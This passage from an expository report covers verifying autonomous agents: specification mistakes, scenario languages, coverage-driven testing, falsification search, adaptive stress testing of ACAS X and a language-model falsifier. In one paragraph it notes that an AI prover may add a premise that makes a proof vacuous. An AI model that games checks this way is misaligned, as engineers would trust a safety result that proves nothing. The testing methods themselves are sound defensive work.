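These studies could count errors because they had reference answers or experts to judge the output, but an author with a new requirement has neither. Bayat and colleagues' system therefore translates each formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm it. This should expose a missing prohibition, but an author who carelessly wrote "eventually" will see "eventually" again and may well approve it. Using a second language model as the judge is less promising. Rosa and colleagues checked GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on whether 24 PDDL problems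 matched their descriptions, and agreed with only 13 of the 24 verdicts. A stronger model might do better, but they did not repeat the check with one.

### When proof becomes cheap

Errors in specifications matter more now that AI can do much of the proving. In 2026, AI agents run by Anthropic produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and agents run by the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills thousands of pages.

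A small, trusted program checks every step of these proofs, so a reader can rely on them after examining only the statement and its definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2, and mathematicians agree on what every symbol means. The classification needs many more definitions, each of which could contain a mistake, but mathematicians can test these against a large body of known results.

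This carries over fairly well to agents whose decisions come from ordinary programs. The definition of the programming language supplies the axioms, and an AI prover could take over tasks such as finding the stronger claim needed to prove that the delivery robot stays out of the closed corridor. The engineer would still have to choose the right formula, because a prover could establish G(*button* → F *stopped*), which sets no deadline, for a robot that takes an hour to stop.

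Formal specification carries over much less well to the physical world, as critics of guaranteed safe AI have objected. "Harm" has no agreed definition, and even a proof that a robot never hits anyone needs assumptions about its camera, its brakes and how fast people walk, which may hold in one building but not in another.

Premises can also make a theorem vacuous. If one premise puts the braking distance below half a metre and another puts it above, they contradict each other and any conclusion follows, including that the robot is safe. Letting a prover suggest its own premises adds to the risk, because adding a premise that removes the difficulty is often the easiest way to finish a proof. Engineers can guard against this by requiring at least one realistic run that satisfies all the premises, and by checking the premises against recordings of the real robot.

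Fast proof can also help with validation. An engineer who had time to try three mutations of a system could try hundreds, or use the prover to check whether a specification permits any of a list of unwanted behaviours. Someone still has to write that list, and most of the faults in the SLEEC rule sets were gaps that their expert authors had missed.

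## Describing the simulated world

Simulation-based verification needs a description of the agent's world as well as a formula for acceptable behaviour. Mistakes in the description do as much damage as mistakes in the formula. The robot with the disconnected camera satisfied a correct rule only because it never encountered a person in the simulation.

### What a simulator has to supply

To test the delivery robot, a simulator needs a model of the environment, including the floor plan, the doors and the grip of the wheels. It needs models of other agents, in this case the people in the hall. It also needs an interface that feeds artificial camera images to the robot's real control software and turns the software's motor commands into movement. Finally, it must record each run as a trace and be able to repeat it, so that engineers can reproduce a failure and test the repair.

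Starting a simulator from the same seed number makes it repeat its "random" choices, but doesn't guarantee an identical run. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) note in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that some industrial simulators and self-driving software produce different runs from identical settings. A test that passes once may therefore fail the next time.

Platforms differ mainly in what they can represent:

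| Kind of platform | What it represents | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-programming platforms, such as Jason | Beliefs, goals, plans and messages between agents | Physics and realistic sensors |
| Robot simulators, such as Gazebo | Bodies, gravity, collisions and sensor readings | Human decisions, which engineers have to program |
| Driving simulators, such as CARLA | Roads, traffic, pedestrians, weather and camera images | Most of what happens away from the road |
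| Simulated workplaces for LLM agents | Files, messages, databases and tools, often with a second language model playing a customer | The physical world |

Engineers can combine platforms, for example by letting agents in Jason decide what a simulated person does in Gazebo.

Support for a platform can also end. In 2022, LG stopped developing LGSVL, the driving simulator that Fremont and colleagues used. Support for the original Gazebo ended in January 2025, and its developers now maintain a successor under the same name. CARLA is still in use, and *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the state-of-the-art driving simulators. Because simulators can be discontinued, it helps to describe test situations in a separate language that more than one simulator can use.

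### One overtaking manoeuvre at four levels

A scenario is a formal description of a family of simulated situations. In practice, engineers also use the word for less formal descriptions and for single situations. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of a standard from an organisation that serves the car industry, distinguishes four levels. Here is one overtaking manoeuvre at each of them:

| Level | What it contains | Example |
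|---|---|---|
| Functional | An informal description in ordinary language | A car catches up with a slower car, overtakes it on the left and returns to its lane. |
| Abstract | Formal constraints that capture the point of the situation | The fast car starts 10–20 m behind the slow car in the same lane. Later it is in the lane to the left. It ends 5–10 m ahead, in the slow car's lane. |
| Logical | A set course of events, with a range for each open parameter | On a given road, the slow car drives at 15–20 m/s. The fast car starts 10–20 m behind and drives at 22–28 m/s. It moves left after 0–1 s and returns after 3–6 s. |
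| Concrete | One value for every parameter | The slow car drives at 20 m/s, and the fast car at 25 m/s from 15 m behind. It moves left after 1 s and returns after 4.5 s, when it is 7.5 m ahead. |

The original scheme had no abstract level. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) dates the first definition of this level to 2021 and compares it with the logical level.

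Logical scenarios are easier to turn into tests than abstract ones, since software only has to pick a number from each range and can produce thousands of tests in seconds. But some combinations make no sense. If the fast car drives at 22 m/s, the slow car at 20 m/s and the gap is 20 m, the fast car is still 8 m behind after 6 seconds, when it is due to return to its lane. An abstract scenario rules this out with constraints, but software has to solve them to find an example, and for some logics no algorithm can always do so.

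Abstract scenarios are better than logical ones for recognising a situation in a recording. A monitor can check directly whether one car started behind another and ended in front. With a logical scenario, it would have to work out whether any choice of parameters reproduces the recorded movements, and there may be no such choice for a human driver's uneven path.

Abstract scenarios can also be much shorter than logical ones. If a car may brake or not in each of 20 seconds, an abstract scenario can permit all 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns with one constraint, while a logical scenario needs a separate parameter for each second. Neurohr and colleagues proved that abstract scenarios can describe some sets of runs that no logical scenario can, but their proof assumes that a car can make a new choice at every instant of continuous time. They expect the two kinds of scenario to be equally expressive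 in practice.

Even a concrete scenario may not determine the whole run. If the car under test comes up behind a slower one, engineers can set where the test car starts and what the slower car does, but the test car's software decides whether to overtake.

### Scenic: a program as a probability distribution

Scenic is a programming language in which a program defines a probability distribution over scenes, as *Scenic* (2018) explains. A scene is the arrangement of all the objects at one moment, and each execution of the program draws one at random. Objects can also have behaviours, which determine how they move once the simulation starts. This short program sets up the overtaking situation:

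```
param map = localPath('ring_road.xodr')
model scenic.domains.driving.model

ego = new Car
slow = new Car following roadDirection for Range(10, 20),
    with behavior FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=Range(15, 20))

require (distance to intersection) > 100
```

The first line loads a road map, and the second loads a library that defines cars, lanes and common driving behaviours. The line `ego = new Car` creates the car under test. It gives no position, so Scenic puts the car at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. It also gives no behaviour, because the software under test will drive the car.

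The next statement places a second car 10 to 20 metres further along the road, with every distance in that range equally likely. This car follows its lane at a random speed between 15 and 20 m/s. The last line requires the ego car to be more than 100 metres from any intersection.

Scenic enforces the requirement by rejection sampling. It draws a complete scene, discards it if it breaks a requirement, and tries again. If 40% of the road is far enough from an intersection, Scenic needs 2.5 attempts on average. Neurohr and colleagues point out that if a requirement is very demanding, Scenic might reject every scene it draws.

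Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to describe a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing in front of a turning car. They used uniform distributions for the delay before the pedestrian sets off (between 7 and 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the pause. Another tool, VerifAI, searched for values that led to unsafe runs, and the team later ran some of the resulting cases on a test track.

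Because a Scenic program assigns probabilities, engineers can estimate how often the car fails under that program, but this is not its failure rate on real roads. A quarter of the scenes in the program above have a gap of less than 12.5 metres only because the author chose a uniform distribution.

### From constraints to a running simulation

A program in ASAM OpenSCENARIO DSL states what must be true of a run, and a tool has to find a run that fits. OpenSCENARIO XML is a separate, older format that lists instructions for a simulator to carry out. Both are current. ASAM (2026) released version 2.2.0 of the DSL in March, and ASAM (2026) dates version 1.4.0 of the XML format to May. The DSL has no built-in way to specify that one speed is more likely than another, but users can attach external code for this (ASAM, 2026).

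Here is an overtaking scenario adapted from Bartocci and colleagues:

```
scenario overtake:
    fast: vehicle
    slow: vehicle

    do parallel:
        slow.drive()
        serial:
            pull_out: fast.drive() with:
                lane(same_as: slow, at: start)
                position([10m..20m], behind: slow, at: start)
                lane(left_of: slow, at: end)
            go_past: fast.drive() with:
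                position([1m..10m], ahead_of: slow, at: end)
            pull_in: fast.drive() with:
                lane(same_as: slow, at: end)
                position([5m..10m], ahead_of: slow, at: end)
```

The slow car drives throughout, while the fast car goes through three stages in order. The program gives no speeds, times or road. Bartocci and colleagues' open-source tool RoadLogic fills these in, using a fragment of the language:

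1. It translates the scenario into an automaton that moves from one stage to the next when the constraints between them are true.
2. It turns the automaton into a problem in answer set programming, in which a solver looks for a collection of facts consistent with a list of logical rules. The road becomes a grid of cells one metre long and one lane wide. At each time step, every car chooses one change of speed or lane. Extra rules forbid collisions, stopping, and lane changes in consecutive steps. The solver adds steps until it finds a plan that meets all the constraints in order.
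3. It converts the plan into points that each car must reach by a certain time. A motion planner then steers the cars through these points in a simulator called CommonRoad.
4. A monitor runs the recorded trace through the automaton from step 1. If the trace does not fit, RoadLogic discards it and makes a new plan.

Suppose the fast car starts 15 metres behind and gains 5 metres every second. A suitable plan puts it in the left lane at second 1. It is 5 metres ahead at second 4 and back in the slow car's lane at second 5, when it is 10 metres ahead. The solver treats changes of speed as instantaneous, which is impossible for a real car, so the last two steps are needed to check whether the plan works.

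Bartocci and colleagues tried seven scenarios, including car-following, several kinds of overtaking and avoiding a parked car. They generated ten simulations of each, and all 70 satisfied their descriptions. Most took minutes to generate. The ten versions of a scenario were very similar because the solver usually found a new plan by changing only the last step of the previous one. Choosing the starting distances and other parameters at random gave much more variety, but some simulations then broke the constraints and others timed out. The study measured how well the simulations matched their descriptions, but did not test whether they exposed faults in a self-driving car.

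One simulation showed that the overtaking scenario was too loose. The fast car moved into the left lane, and then the slow car moved into that lane behind it. The run satisfied every constraint because the fast car was now ahead in the same lane, but this was not the intended kind of overtaking. The corrected scenario requires the slow car to be in a particular lane at the start and at the end. Under the language's definition, the slow car could still change lanes in between, as long as it came back.

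The monitor cannot detect such an error in the constraints. It would also miss a mistake in translating the scenario, since the planner and the monitor use the same automaton. Bartocci and colleagues therefore also inspected the simulations by eye.

### Coverage-driven verification

Engineers also need to know when they have simulated enough. Coverage-driven verification measures how much of a system the tests have exercised, and uses the result to choose further tests. The method comes from chip design, and Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015), in *Coverage-Driven Verification*, applied it to a robot that hands objects to people. It has four components:

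- A **generator** produces the tests.
- A **driver** sends each part of a test to the right component of the simulator, such as the simulated hand or voice.
- A **checker** monitors the requirements during each run.
- A **coverage collector** records what the tests have exercised.

In *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016), a robot helps a person assemble a table. The person asks for a leg, the robot holds one out, and the person says they are ready. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand near it and is pulling on it.

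The generator first produces an abstract test, such as "ask for a leg, say you are ready, look at the leg", then fills in details such as how long the person speaks and the exact angle of the head. The test controls the simulated person, and the robot's software reacts to what its simulated sensors detect. This avoids feeding the software combinations of inputs that could never occur.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues measured three kinds of coverage. Code coverage is the share of the robot's program that the tests execute. Requirement coverage shows whether a test creates a situation in which a requirement applies, since a requirement that never applies passes vacuously. Cross-product coverage counts combinations of human and robot behaviour, such as the person asking for four legs and the robot releasing all of them. None of these measures shows whether the robot behaved correctly, so the checker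 tests that separately.

### BDI agents as test generators

Random tests rarely complete a handover, because the person has to do several things in the right order. In *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) therefore used BDI agents to generate tests. They modelled the person, the sensors and the robot's program as agents in Jason. Another agent gives these agents beliefs, for instance that the person wants two legs or has become bored, and they select plans accordingly. The generator records what they do, removes the robot's part and uses the rest as an abstract test. The BDI agents thus simulate the robot's surroundings, and the software under test is an ordinary Python program.

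The researchers compared this with random generation and with a model checker, which produced tests by finding runs of a timed model that reached chosen situations. Each method supplied 160 tests for the table-assembly robot:

| Measure | Random | Model checking | BDI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of human and robot behaviour reached, out of 14 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Tests in which the robot did not decide about the leg in time | 4 | 50 | 16 |
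| Tests in which it did not release the leg to a person who was ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Tests that violated the rule for a person who was not ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tests in which it closed its hand too near the person | 31 | 2 | 4 |

The BDI tests quickly reached 92% coverage of the robot's code, the highest of any method. The BDI model was also easier to build, taking about 6 hours compared with 10.5 for the timed model.

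Araiza-Illan and colleagues concluded that BDI agents were the most effective at finding violations, because only the BDI tests violated all four of these requirements. The evidence for this is weak. The rule about a person who was not ready applied in 65 BDI tests and 97 model-checking tests, and both of its violations were in BDI tests. If the violations had been equally likely in any of these 162 tests, both would have been in BDI tests about 16% of the time. Both violations also came from the robot deciding too late, a fault the other methods had already revealed through violations of a different requirement.

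Random tests were much better than BDI tests at exposing cases where the robot closed its hand near the person, the most obvious danger in the table. An engineer who kept only the BDI tests would have had 4 examples of this fault to study instead of 31. The paper does not explain the difference, but it may be that a simulated person who ignores the normal procedure is more likely to have a hand in the wrong place.

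The second experiment used a home-care robot that fetches food and checks the fridge in a flat with a small dog. With 50 tests each, all three methods reached every group of behaviours and found violations of all four requirements. BDI tests again covered the most code, at 86%, but their advantage over random tests was smaller this time. Collisions with the dog often knocked the robot over and ended its work, however good the test was.

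The coverage figures also depend on how engineers group the possible combinations. The 14 groups for the table-assembly robot summarise 6,500 combinations, so a method can reach every group while testing few of the combinations in each.

Choosing the agents' beliefs is also a problem, since 38 possible beliefs allow 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, selections. *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) automated the choice with reinforcement learning, which rewarded selections according to how many of the agents' plans they covered. The resulting tests reached high code coverage and were more varied than those from beliefs chosen by hand or at random.

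### Situations that nobody described

The main weakness of all these methods is that they simulate only situations the description allows. The simulated person at the table can get bored, but cannot faint or hand the leg to a child. The flat contains a dog only because someone thought to include one. High coverage does not reveal such omissions, because engineers calculate coverage from their own list of possibilities.

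One partial remedy is to compare the list with recordings of real driving. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) defines features of a drive in temporal logic and uses software to find which combinations are missing from the recordings. In one example, a car turns left at a junction while another car approaches and a pedestrian crosses. Each of these three features can be present or absent, which gives eight classes of situation. The recording contains one of them, so coverage is 12.5%, and the software can list the other seven for engineers to simulate. Organising the features in a tree excludes impossible combinations, such as overtaking on a road with one lane. But if nobody has defined a feature for objects lying on the road, coverage can reach 100% even when the recordings contain no such objects.

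Engineers can also start from events that surprised them. ASAM recommends taking a real collision, identifying which relations between the vehicles made it dangerous, and writing those relations as an abstract scenario. A tool can then generate many variants on different roads and at different speeds. With this method, engineers extend the description only after something has gone wrong, though the first failure may occur in a simulator.

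Existing scenario programs can also help find gaps. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) uses Scenic programs to search labelled sensor data for real scenes that match them. Engineers could use the same search to find recorded scenes that match none of their programs, and write new programs for those. The labels limit what this can find, since the search cannot distinguish a road with an unlabelled mattress on it from an empty road.

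## Searching a simulator for failures

A scenario usually allows far more runs than anyone can simulate, and the dangerous ones may be rare. Falsification means searching a simulator's inputs for a run that violates the specification, using the results of earlier runs to choose the next inputs. It works best when the specification gives each run a number instead of a yes or no, because the number distinguishes runs that nearly violated the specification from runs that were never close.

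### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes quantities that vary continuously, such as speed and distance. Its basic formulas are inequalities of the form *h* ≥ 0, so "speed ≤ 120" is written as 120 − *speed* ≥ 0. STL combines these with ¬, ∧ and the operators U, F and G, but it has no X, because continuous time has no next moment. U, F and G can have time limits. G[0,20] means "at every moment of the next 20 seconds", and F[0,20] means "at some moment in the next 20 seconds".

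The robustness of a formula is the margin by which a trace satisfies it (positive) or violates it (negative). There are several definitions. According to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), the most common one in testing and monitoring uses minimums and maximums. Writing ρ(φ, *t*) for the robustness of φ at time *t*, its main rules are:

- **Atom:** ρ(*h* ≥ 0, *t*) is the value of *h* at time *t*.
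- **Negation:** ρ(¬φ, *t*) = −ρ(φ, *t*).
- **Conjunction:** ρ(φ ∧ ψ, *t*) is the smaller of ρ(φ, *t*) and ρ(ψ, *t*).
- **Always:** ρ(G[*a*,*b*] φ, *t*) is the lowest value of ρ(φ) between times *t* + *a* and *t* + *b*.
- **Eventually:** ρ(F[*a*,*b*] φ, *t*) is the highest value of ρ(φ) in the same period.

The robustness of φ → ψ is therefore the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ). A robustness of zero is inconclusive. "Speed ≤ 120" and "speed < 120" have the same robustness, but a car that peaks at exactly 120 satisfies only the first.

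### A car that must not exceed 120

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a standard test problem, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car's speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, written as G[0,20](*speed* ≤ 120). By the rules above, the robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that period.

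The simulation lasts 50 seconds. An input sets the throttle, from 0 to 100, at seven evenly spaced moments and the brake, from 0 to 325, at three. Software fills in smooth curves between these points, so ten numbers describe the whole input. Here are two examples:

| Throttle settings | Brake settings | Highest speed in first 20 s | Robustness | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 119.6 | about +0.4 | Satisfied |
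| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 120.2 | about −0.2 | Violated |

The first car does exceed 120 shortly afterwards, but the specification covers only the first 20 seconds. The second run is a counterexample.

Looking for a failure is now a minimisation problem. The simulator produces a trace *M*(*u*) from input *u*, and the search varies the ten numbers in *u* to make ρ(φ, *M*(*u*)) as low as possible, stopping once it falls below zero. A car that never moves has a robustness of 120, and the first car in the table has 0.4. Both satisfy the specification, but the input that gave 0.4 is far more promising because its robustness is closer to zero.

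These ten numbers describe what a driver does. When engineers test an autonomous agent, its own software drives, so the search instead controls disturbances such as gusts of wind, sensor noise and the movements of other vehicles.

### Choosing the next input

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) compares black-box methods, which run the agent's software without inspecting it. These methods suit agents built on large neural networks.

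**Random sampling** ignores the results of earlier runs. It works well if failures are common and simulations take little compute. On a different specification for the same car, which limits the engine speed, it found a counterexample after 7.6 simulations on average. On the speed limit of 120, it found none in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. The car has to accelerate almost as hard as it can to break that limit. If this requires the four throttle settings and two brake settings that affect the first 20 seconds to all fall within the most favourable 5% of their ranges, a random input would succeed about once in 64 million tries.

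**Simulated annealing** makes a small random change to the current input and simulates the result. It keeps the change if the robustness falls. If the robustness rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−βΔ). With β = 0.1, it accepts a rise of 2 about 82% of the time, and with β = 1 only about 14% of the time. A typical search starts with a small β, so that it can escape from an input that has lower robustness than its neighbours but is still safe, and increases β later. The method needs only the robustness from the simulator, but it may take many runs.

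**Bayesian optimisation** suits simulators that take minutes or hours per run. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the robustness of untried inputs, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It then simulates an input whose predicted robustness is low or very uncertain. The usual model, a Gaussian process, works poorly when inputs consist of many numbers or when there are many past results.

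**Tree search** builds an input one step at a time, so that many runs can share the same opening. One version, the rapidly exploring random tree, picks a random target state, finds the closest state it has already reached, and tries a disturbance that leads from there towards it. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab describes how this exposed failures of an adaptive cruise control system that involved complicated movements by the car in front. This method requires access to the simulator's state and a sensible measure of distance between states. Las Vegas tree search instead favours extreme inputs, such as full throttle for the whole run, because they are more likely to cause failures, and it divides time only as finely as necessary.

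**Reinforcement learning** trains a policy that chooses each disturbance based on the current state. The method suits long runs because the policy does not have to represent the whole sequence. It can also handle randomness that the search does not control. But it can require very many simulations, and the training is often hard to get right.

### Testing a ship against traffic rules

*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) applied falsification to an agent that steers a ship. In certain encounters with another ship, the rules require the agent to give way by turning noticeably and removing the risk of collision within set times. The search controls the other ship.

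As with the robot whose camera was disconnected, the agent satisfies these rules vacuously if no encounter ever happens. Müller and colleagues' search therefore first minimises how far the ships are from an encounter and, once there is one, minimises the margin by which the agent obeys the rule. The other ship has to follow its own traffic rules, so the search cannot produce violations just by making that ship behave unreasonably.

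An agent trained on random scenarios complied in 78.3% of random test encounters, but in only 35.9% of those produced by the search. The search had generated these scenarios against other agents, so the weaknesses it found were not specific to one agent. When Müller and colleagues trained agents on the search's scenarios, the agents complied in about 90% of random encounters and 72% of those from the search. They did about equally well whether the scenarios came from simulated annealing or either of two other optimisers. However, they reached their destination in fewer than half of the random scenarios, compared with 75% for the original agent, so part of the improvement may have come from doing their main task less well.

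### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for the most likely failure instead of the one with the lowest robustness. Their method gives a reinforcement learning algorithm these rewards:

- at the end of a run that contains a failure, a fixed bonus *R*
- at the end of any other run, −*d*, where *d* is the distance by which the run missed a failure
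- at every earlier step, log *p*(*x* | *s*), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance *x* in state *s*

The miss distance guides the search towards a first failure. After that, the logarithms steer it towards more probable ones, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose one collision needs two events that each have a probability of 0.1, and another needs two events with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001. The sequences have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0005, and their logarithms add up to −4.6 and −7.6, so the first scores higher. The bonus must be large enough that an unlikely failure still scores higher than a likely run without a failure.

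Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They received the system as a compiled program and could not see its internal state. The search therefore chose the seed for the simulator's random number generator at each step, and could return to an earlier point by replaying the same seeds. It stored the sequences of seeds in a tree and explored branches that had earned high rewards or had rarely been tried.

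Two aircraft had a near mid-air collision if they came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The researchers had chosen starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, so these figures are not collision rates. Given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none.

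One failure came from how the aircraft coordinate. Each pair exchanges messages about which aircraft should climb and which should descend. With three aircraft, all three can receive conflicting messages, and then none gets out of the others' way. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the system it was meant to replace, and searched for cases where only one of them failed. In 27,000 paths for each comparison, they found 28 near collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. The result agrees with conventional simulations in which ACAS X was safer overall, but also shows that replacing TCAS would introduce some new failures.

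### A language model that proposes the inputs

Most of these methods treat the throttle as a number between 0 and 100 and ignore its name. In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues introduced LLM-Falsifier, in which a language model proposes each input. The prompt contains the STL formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten attempts with their results. It also gives the critical time, the moment that determined the robustness. After the near miss at 119.6, for instance, the prompt shows that the robustness came from the speed at 20 seconds, which suggests holding the throttle open for longer.

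They tested LLM-Falsifier on 21 specifications from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, and compared it with the results in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). They ranked tools by how many of ten attempts found a counterexample, and then by the average number of simulations in the successful attempts. Using GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 specifications, tying on two and needing fewer simulations than every competitor on the other 12. On six specifications, it found a counterexample on the first simulation in all ten attempts.

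LLM-Falsifier did much worse on some of the other specifications. On four, it never found a counterexample, although the best competing tool always did. On one specification for a neural-network controller, it succeeded once in ten attempts, while random sampling succeeded every time, after 38.6 simulations on average. LLM-Falsifier stopped after 100 simulations and its competitors after 1,500, which accounts for some of its failures but not those on the neural-network controller specification.

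Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prompt helped, using the smaller GPT-5 nano. These are some of their results, with the number of successful attempts out of ten in brackets:

| Specification | Numbers only | Plus formula and signal names | Plus output values | Plus critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed at most 120 for 20 s | 25.2 (9) | 1.4 (10) | 1.4 (10) | 1.2 (10) |
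| Car: if engine speed stays at or below 3,000 for 30 s, speed is at most 35 for the first 4 s | 42.6 (7) | 33.9 (9) | 15.3 (10) | 9.7 (10) |
| Neural-network controller (NNx) | 1.0 (10) | 1.0 (10) | 1.0 (10) | 1.0 (10) |
| Chasing cars (CC5) | 12.0 (10) | 59.0 (5) | 49.5 (4) | 29.0 (7) |

Names and the formula made the biggest difference on the speed-limit specification, where the right input is obvious to anyone who knows what a throttle does. Feedback from earlier runs helped more on the second specification, which is harder because the car has to gain speed quickly while its engine turns slowly. On CC5, the extra information made the search worse.

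Running fewer simulations does not necessarily save time. GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per round on the car, so ten rounds would take nearly 14 minutes. The method therefore makes most sense when each simulation is slow or expensive.

### Whether the model had seen the answers

The benchmarks and some of their counterexamples are public. Ernst et al. (2022), in *ARCH-COMP 2022*, announced a public archive of the traces that competitors had submitted for validation. A language model could have learned counterexamples, or at least how the benchmark systems behave, from its training data. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did not test for this, and their comparison of prompts cannot rule it out, because the terms "throttle" and "speed ≤ 120" would help a model recall a benchmark as well as reason about it.

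Other results suggest that GPT-5 mini was not simply recalling known counterexamples. It never found a counterexample to two specifications about the car's gears, although they use the same public car model and other tools had already found counterexamples to both. A better explanation for these failures, from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, is that gears take only whole-number values, so the robustness stays the same over large regions and gives the search no direction.

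Memory also isn't needed to explain the most impressive successes. On the speed limit, an open model that showed its reasoning concluded that it needed "high throttle 100, low brake 0". A program with no knowledge of cars could find this counterexample in at most four simulations by starting with the four inputs that hold each pedal at its minimum or maximum throughout. On NNx, GPT-5 nano succeeded at the first attempt even when its prompt contained neither the formula nor any names, so its default guess must have happened to work.

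Recall of exact answers therefore explains the overall pattern poorly, but general familiarity with these systems may still have helped LLM-Falsifier on the harder specifications. Researchers could test this by running it on an unpublished simulator, or by altering the public ones until the known counterexamples no longer work. They should also compare LLM-Falsifier with current tools, since *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, July 2026) contains a newer round of results.

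### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure does not prove that the system is safe. Random sampling never broke the speed limit of 120 in up to 15,000 simulations, even though holding the accelerator fully down breaks it. Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of their 100 two-aircraft searches, and could not tell whether none was possible from those starting positions or the search had missed one.

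Engineers also couldn't try every input. Even if the car's ten settings could each take only ten values, there would be 10 billion combinations. Engineers can measure how evenly their tests fill this space, for example by finding the largest region without a test, but a small group of failures can still lie between the tests. The Stanford AI Lab post lists as an open question how sure engineers can be that a system is safe after a search finds no failures.

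### How units can mislead the search

Robustness compares margins that may be in different units. Suppose a specification requires a car's speed to stay at or below 120 and its engine to stay at or below 4,500 revolutions per minute. In one run, the speed peaks at 100 and the engine at 4,400. The margins are 20 and 100, so the robustness is the smaller margin, 20, and the search concentrates on speed. If the engineer instead records engine speed in thousands of revolutions per minute, the second margin becomes 0.1, and the search concentrates on the engine. The choice of units can therefore misdirect the search, although it never turns a satisfied specification into a violated one.

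Dividing each quantity by its range would help, although Corso and colleagues point out that engineers may not know the range in advance. Müller and colleagues convert every margin into time. A distance becomes the time a ship would need to cover it at top speed, and an angle becomes the time the ship would need to turn that far at its maximum rate. These times are at least comparable, since each roughly measures how soon the ship could switch between satisfying and violating a condition.

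### Failures that hardly ever happen

A search can also find failures that are too improbable to matter. An oncoming car can always swerve into an autonomous car's lane too late for any software to avoid the crash. Minimising robustness can make this worse, because the most violent collision may have lower robustness than a common one.

Adaptive stress testing favours likely failures, but many of those it found for ACAS X were very rare in practice. In some, the pilot first flew in the opposite direction to the instruction. In others, an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues considered these sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the earlier warnings that the real system gives pilots about nearby aircraft. Making ACAS X intervene earlier would prevent some of these collisions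 but also produce more unnecessary alerts.

The method's estimate of which failures are likely is therefore only as accurate as the probabilities it assigns to disturbances. The most likely failure may also account for only a small part of the total risk, and estimating how often the system fails requires different methods.

### From search to proof

No algorithm can decide in general whether every run of a continuous system satisfies an STL formula. Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define a variant of STL for which an algorithm can decide this. They divide time into fixed ticks, assume that signals stay constant between ticks, and allow each variable only finitely many values. They can then translate the formula into a version of LTL and check it with Spin, the model checker that Bordini and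 colleagues used for BDI agents.

Spin took 66 seconds to verify that whenever the upper chambers activate in a model of the human heart, the lower chambers activate 180 to 240 milliseconds later. It also found that a pedestrian crossing did not always show the walk signal within the required time.

A positive result covers every run of the model, but real signals do not stay constant between ticks. Roop and colleagues propose sampling at no less than twice a signal's highest frequency. This preserves enough information to reconstruct the signal but does not guarantee that a sample falls on its peak. A wave that peaks at 1 and is sampled four times per cycle may never show a value above 0.71. A car that exceeded 120 only between two ticks could likewise pass the check, so engineers would need to limit how much its speed can change within a tick and lower the threshold to match.

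## What simulation results show about the real system

The searches in the previous section steer towards failures, so the share of their runs that fail does not show how often a system would fail in use. To estimate that rate, engineers have to draw runs at random and make each situation as likely in the simulator as in real operation. The estimate still applies only to the simulator, and engineers need separate evidence that it holds for the real system.

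### What a clean record proves

Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 simulated trips without entering the closed corridor. Let *p* be the unknown probability that a trip violates the corridor rule. If the trips are independent, the chance of *n* trips without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, engineers reject any value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ < 0.05

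Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) < ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the condition becomes approximately *p* > 3/*n*. After *n* trips without a failure, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. For 1,000 trips, this limit is 0.3%.

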